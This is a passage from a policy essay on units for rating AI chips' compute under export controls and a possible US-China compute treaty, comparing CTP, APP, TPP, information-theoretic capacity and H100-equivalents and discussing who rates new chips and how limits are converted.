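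CTP ranked some computers wrongly, and raising the threshold could not fix that. Cheap processors had gained circuits for short multimedia operations, and counting those operations could overstate the processors' scientific capability by a factor of two. The formula also arguably understated vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers. By then CTP was so complicated that even experts with the maker's confidential data had trouble agreeing on a computer's correct rating.

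The Congressional Research Service (2003) found no consensus on a replacement. Proposals since 1999 had ranged from counting processors to including memory and interconnect bandwidth. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, all of them raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data.

Officials settled on Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which counts only floating-point operations of 64 bits or more:

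APP = sum, over all processors, of (64-bit operations per second × weight)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, based roughly on how well each kind had performed on a range of applications. The result is in weighted teraFLOPS (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. The main threshold in 2006 was 0.75 WT.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives a Cray XT3 supercomputer with 4,096 AMD Opteron processors an adjusted peak performance (APP) of 6.39 weighted teraflops (WT). If a buyer puts the same processors into four-processor servers and connects them by Ethernet, the APP is 0.00624 WT, however many servers there are. This is because the exporter adds up processors across servers only if a proprietary high-performance network joins them. The Cray's rating is therefore 1,024 times that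 of the Ethernet system, although both have the same arithmetic capacity.

Officials accepted this gap because Chinese organisations could already build such clusters from ordinary parts, and the officials wanted to concentrate on machines they could still control. A treaty meant to count all AI compute would have to close the gap. The guide lists InfiniBand, which now connects many large AI clusters, among the ordinary networks, so a data centre with 100,000 H100s could count as a single server under this rule.

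APP is also a poor measure of AI chips because it ignores short number formats. Google's TPUs have no 64-bit floating-point circuits, so their APP would be zero. The next table shows how much one operation counts under each US unit, relative to a 64-bit operation. The 2022 column is for a chip that keeps its running sums in 32 bits.

| Bit length | CTP (1991) | APP (2006) | 2022 measure | TPP (2023) |
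|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.063 |

Suppose a chip doubles its speed each time the bit length halves. Its 8-bit rating would be 3.3 times its 64-bit rating under CTP's adjustment, 4 times under the 2022 measure, and equal to it under TPP. The 2022 measure lasted only a year, partly because NVIDIA quickly designed chips around the accompanying limit on links.

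Old units can stay in use after they have served their purpose. Intel still publishes APP ratings for its processors, along with a figure in gigaFLOPS that US officials introduced in 2007. But the old texts are clearer than the TPP notes in places. The CTP rules refer to a maker's claims in "a manual or brochure", which confirms that "annual" in the current rule is a typo. Under the CTP rules, if a computer can't run all its computing units at once, the exporter uses the combination with the highest rating. Under a similar clause, the H100's general cores would add to its TPP only if they could run at the same time as its Tensor Cores.

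### Measuring computing as information

Hawkins and Vuduc regard these changes as ad hoc corrections to a poor unit, the floating-point operation. They propose measuring computing with information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in 1948 to measure communication.

The basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about a value before anyone sees it. If the value *x* occurs with probability *p(x)*, the entropy in bits is:

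H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. An 8-bit number has an entropy of 8 bits if all 256 values are equally likely, and less if some are more common than others.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing a computation's inputs, X, reduces the uncertainty about its outputs, Y:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The last term is the uncertainty about the output that remains once the inputs are known. It is zero for a digital chip that makes no random errors. A chip that gives the same answer for every input has an output entropy of zero, so it does no work by this measure.

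Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any distribution of inputs can produce. It depends only on the hardware, so it could serve as a rating. Multiplying it by the number of operations per second gives a speed in bits per second.

If a chip multiplies two independent 8-bit whole numbers and every value is equally likely, the entropies of the inputs add up to 16 bits. Hawkins and Vuduc estimate capacity as the smaller of the total input bits and the total output bits, which is 16 bits if the chip keeps the full 16-bit result and 8 bits if it keeps only 8 bits of it.

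The estimate of 16 bits is slightly too high, because different inputs can have the same product, as 3 × 8 and 4 × 6 do. Multiplying two whole numbers from 0 to 255 can give only about 17,600 different results, so the output carries at most log₂ 17,600, or about 14.1 bits.

TPP gives an 8-bit multiply-accumulate (MAC) the same value, 2 × 8 = 16. The 2 stands for a multiplication and an addition in the US formula, and for the two inputs in the information estimate. An H100's TPP of 15,832 can therefore be read as 15,832 trillion bits entering its multipliers each second.

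The two measures differ when the inputs have unequal lengths. Multiplying a 4-bit weight by a 16-bit number involves 20 input bits, but TPP counts 32 (2 × 16). They also differ slightly for formats that use several codes for "not a number". Hawkins and Vuduc calculate that FP16 carries 97.85 percent of the information that 16 bits could hold, and that one of the two FP8 layouts carries 99.24 percent of what 8 bits could. These gaps are too small to justify grading formats by quality, so the theory supports TPP's equal treatment of formats with the same bit length.

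It also supports counting only the dense rate. If a weight is known in advance to be zero, multiplying by it resolves no uncertainty and adds nothing to the count. A zero in an unpredictable position carries some information. For example, an 8-bit weight that is zero seven times out of eight, and otherwise equally likely to take any nonzero value, has an entropy of about 1.5 bits.

Information capacity could also be used to rate chips that make random errors, such as analogue processors. If 5 percent of the output bits flip at random, each bit carries 71 percent as much information as it would without errors. TPP cannot account for this loss.

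Matrix units are difficult to count, however, because the total depends on whether an inspector treats each multiplication as a separate channel or the whole calculation as one. Multiplying two 128-by-128 tables of 8-bit numbers takes about 2.1 million MACs, which at 16 bits each gives 33.6 million bits. But the two tables together contain only 262,144 bits, and the result can't carry more information about them than that, so the first count is 128 times higher than the second. Hawkins and Vuduc add up the capacities of parallel units that are independent, but the multipliers in a matrix unit share their inputs. The parties could agree to count each multiplication separately, but that would return them to a measure very close to TPP.

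The work a chip actually does would be even harder to count this way, because mutual information depends on the data. Inspectors would need to know how often each value occurred in a model's weights and in its users' text, which companies and governments keep secret. An owner could also claim that the values were repetitive and that the chips had therefore done little work. For a treaty, the theory is more useful for checking the rating formula than for measuring use.

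### Whether each architecture needs its own measure

AI chips are becoming less alike, so analysts could instead give up on a single number and keep a separate model of each architecture. Each model would include the architecture's bottlenecks in design, manufacturing and deployment, and analysts would revise it when engineers remove one of those bottlenecks. For example, a GPU loses time waiting for data from its memory, while a wafer-scale chip may not have enough room for the AI model. Other companies' designs also vary. FuriosaAI builds its chips around tensor contractions, which combine tables of more than two dimensions in one operation. d-Matrix does arithmetic in or next to the memory, and Taalas builds a particular AI model into the silicon.

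That would suit intelligence agencies and forecasters, who need to know which kind of chip will improve fastest. It is much less suitable for a legal limit, because the parties would still need to add up compute across architectures, and each model would contain many judgments that a government could dispute.

Hawkins and Vuduc's framework also suggests that the designs are easier to compare than they look. It treats memory and links as further stages in the same channel. Moving memory onto the chip can let the arithmetic units run closer to their full capacity, but it doesn't change that capacity. FuriosaAI's contractions still consist of multiplications and additions, which an inspector can count.

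A chip with a built-in model is harder to count because its weights never change. Each multiplier therefore has only one variable input, and the TPP notes don't mention fixed inputs. Under the CTP rules, exporters had to ignore unusually short times for operations on predetermined numbers, such as multiplication by 0 or 1. Excluding all operations on fixed weights would leave a large capacity to serve users uncounted. Counting them in full would use up an allowance meant for training, although the chip can't train another model. It seems better to register such chips in a separate category. A chip's architecture would then determine which limit applies to it, but arithmetic would be counted the same way for every chip.

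### Comparing the candidates

The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted a rating that was easy to calculate, independent of software, open to government audit and expressed as one number. A treaty between rivals must also treat chipmakers equally and provide some protection against chips designed to fit just under a limit.

| Unit | Public inputs | Equal treatment of makers | Resistance to threshold designs | Fit with new architectures | Ease of measurement |
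|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | Available for most chips sold commercially | Good, if all makers count the same units | Weak against chips with fast memory | Good for digital chips | Fairly easy |
| H100-equivalents | As for TPP | Depends on the number format | Weak, especially with a fixed format | Poor if a chip lacks that format | Fairly easy |
| Benchmark scores | Few for Huawei, none for Cerebras | Poor while software differs | Poor, since owners can hold back | Good once software exists | Slow and costly |
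| Information capacity | Needs extra design details | Good, once the parties define an operation | As for TPP | Best, as it covers noisy chips | Hard for matrix units |
| Several separate limits | Needs the most data | Good, if the parties test links and memory alike | Best | Good, if the limits cover on-chip memory | Needs several tests |

Of the candidate units in the table, only benchmark scores reflect what a chip achieves in practice, but they depend heavily on software. According to the Bureau's guide, tuning can double a computer's performance on some applications.

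H100-equivalents are popular because people can picture them, but two versions of the same draft define them differently. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets one H100 at a TPP of 15,824, while *Article II*, a version of the draft's definitions on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses 15,840. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is therefore 253,184 TPP in the first version and 253,440 in the second, so a cluster rated at 253,300 would need monitoring only under the first. The website's version also has no memory limit, so it would not cover 11 Ascend 910Cs, which the other version would. A treaty could still use H100-equivalents for public totals, but it should set its legal limits in TPP.

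TPP with a separate limit on memory bandwidth seems the best choice for now. Inspectors can calculate and test TPP, it applies to all four makers' chips, and information theory supports it reasonably well. Its main weakness is in handling chips with little arithmetic capacity and very fast memory, like NVIDIA's H20, and the bandwidth limit addresses that. Adding more limits would close more gaps, but each would need its own definition, test and revisions.

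### Who rates a new chip

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives technical questions to a Coalition Technical Body, whose Director-General proposes changes to definitions and safeguards. An Executive Council sits above it and at first has only two members, the United States and China. Each can veto the technical body's decisions, and the Council acts only by consensus.

In an emergency, the Director-General can change some limits at once, including the size of a covered cluster, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The Director-General cannot use this power to change the definition of an H100-equivalent. If a new chip exploited a flaw in TPP, the Director-General could cut the cluster limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 8 but could not correct the formula. After 30 days, the state that benefited from the flaw could veto the lower limit too.

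The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance how to handle disagreements. A maker would declare a new chip's design before installing it, the technical body would calculate the TPP, and a joint team would time some samples. Until the timing was done, the chip would count at a provisional rating set high on purpose. This could be the maker's highest claim or the chip's die area multiplied by the highest performance density on the register, whichever is greater. At the B300's density of 34, an 800-square-millimetre chip from a secretive state laboratory would count as 27,200 TPP. A Cerebras WSE-3 would count as 2,000,000 TPP, its rating at the advertised speed. Its owner would then have a strong reason to let inspectors time it, whereas under a veto the owner benefits from delay.

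If new chips receive high provisional ratings, a rival might dispute every one to use up the other side's allowance. To prevent this, the result of the joint test would stand if the two sides had not agreed within, say, 60 days. This rule works for questions of fact, such as clock speed. A standing commission would decide questions of interpretation, such as whether vector units count, and its answers would apply to every maker.

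The register also needs a test for which chips to include that doesn't assume today's designs. Notes on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies suggest recognising AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and matrix units, but say that designs will change. Cerebras wafers already lack HBM, which is another argument for a single low minimum TPP.

### Agreed counting rules in arms control

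Rivals can agree on a count that both know is inexact, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the START treaty of 1991. Inspectors could not keep track of how many cruise missiles each bomber carried, so the treaty assigned a number to each type. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads and a Soviet one as 8, although either could be equipped for up to twice that many. These numbers applied to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers of this kind, and each additional one counted as the number of missiles it was equipped for. A bomber not equipped for such missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry.

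A compute treaty could do the same by listing an agreed TPP for each exact chip model in an annex. Inspectors would then only need to identify and count the chips, and differences between individual chips of the same model would not affect the total. START also set up a joint commission to settle compliance questions and decide how the treaty applied to new kinds of weapon. The technical body could do both for chips.

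START's discount for bombers was deliberate, since bombers are slower than missiles and less suited to a surprise attack. But a discount encourages states to build more of whatever it covers. If a compute treaty counted chips for serving users at half their TPP, both sides would develop such chips, and engineers would look for ways to train on them. The agreed numbers should therefore stay close to measured capacity unless the parties want to favour a kind of chip. APP's weights carried a similar risk, because its definition of a vector processor required registers that hold at least 64 numbers. A maker that shortened its registers to hold 63 would have reduced its processor's weight from 0.9 to 0.3.

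### Changing the weights and re-rating old chips

Replacing CTP took about seven years. Alternatives appeared from 1999, US agencies studied the question in 2004, and the United States and Japan proposed APP in 2005. The 40 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, accepted APP that December, and the United States issued its rule in April 2006. AI chips change too fast for a revision to take that long. The parties could review the unit every two years and agree on conditions that automatically trigger an earlier review, such as any chip's highest TPP exceeding its 8-bit TPP by more than 25 percent. The highest TPP of NVIDIA's B300 is 50 percent above its 8-bit TPP, so that chip would already have triggered a review.

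If a review changes the weights, the parties have to convert existing limits. In 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security converted its lesser thresholds by finding a chip whose CTP matched the old threshold and calculating that chip's APP. A threshold of 6 MTOPS corresponded roughly to an Intel 386, so it became 0.00001 WT. The converted limit depends on which chip is used. If the parties decided to rate every chip at its 8-bit speed, a limit of 12,000,000 TPP would stay the same if converted using the H100 but fall to 8,000,000 if converted using the B300.

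Re-rating can also shift the balance between states even if their chip stocks stay the same. Suppose the United States has 100,000 B300s, China has 300,000 Ascend 950s, and each has a limit of 6 billion TPP. The table shows how many of the same chips each could add before and after a switch to 8-bit ratings, depending on what happens to the limits.

| Treatment of the limits | US limit (billions) | More B300s allowed | Chinese limit (billions) | More Ascend 950s allowed |
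|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 6.0 | 11,100 | 6.0 | 450,000 |
| Both stay the same | 6.0 | 66,700 | 6.0 | 450,000 |
| Both fall by the same share as the combined total | 4.6 | 28,200 | 4.6 | 277,000 |
| Each falls by the same share as that state's own total | 4.0 | 11,100 | 6.0 | 450,000 |

Only the last option preserves the original bargain, but it gives the two states unequal limits on paper, which may be hard to defend at home. It also works only if both states keep buying the same kinds of chip. An American company that wanted H100s instead would have room for about 25,000 rather than 38,000, because the H100's rating would not have changed.

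The parties could avoid converting the limits by applying new weights only to newly registered chips. Identical B300s would then count differently depending on when their owners registered them, and each side would hurry to register chips that the new weights would count more heavily. Re-rating every chip on the same date seems fairer. Publishing both the old and new totals for a year beforehand would let governments negotiate the limits and the formula together.

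Corrections of fact should work differently. If tests show that a chip is faster than its maker declared, every registered unit should get the higher rating at once, because the parties did not allow for the error when they made the agreement. Paid upgrades raise a similar problem. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide to APP, exporters rate a computer as shipped and recalculate if the maker later unlocks more speed for a fee. They also leave out processors hidden from the programmer. An export office can accept this because it can hold the seller responsible. Under a treaty, the seller and the owner may be on the same side, which is another reason to count any capacity that firmware could unlock.
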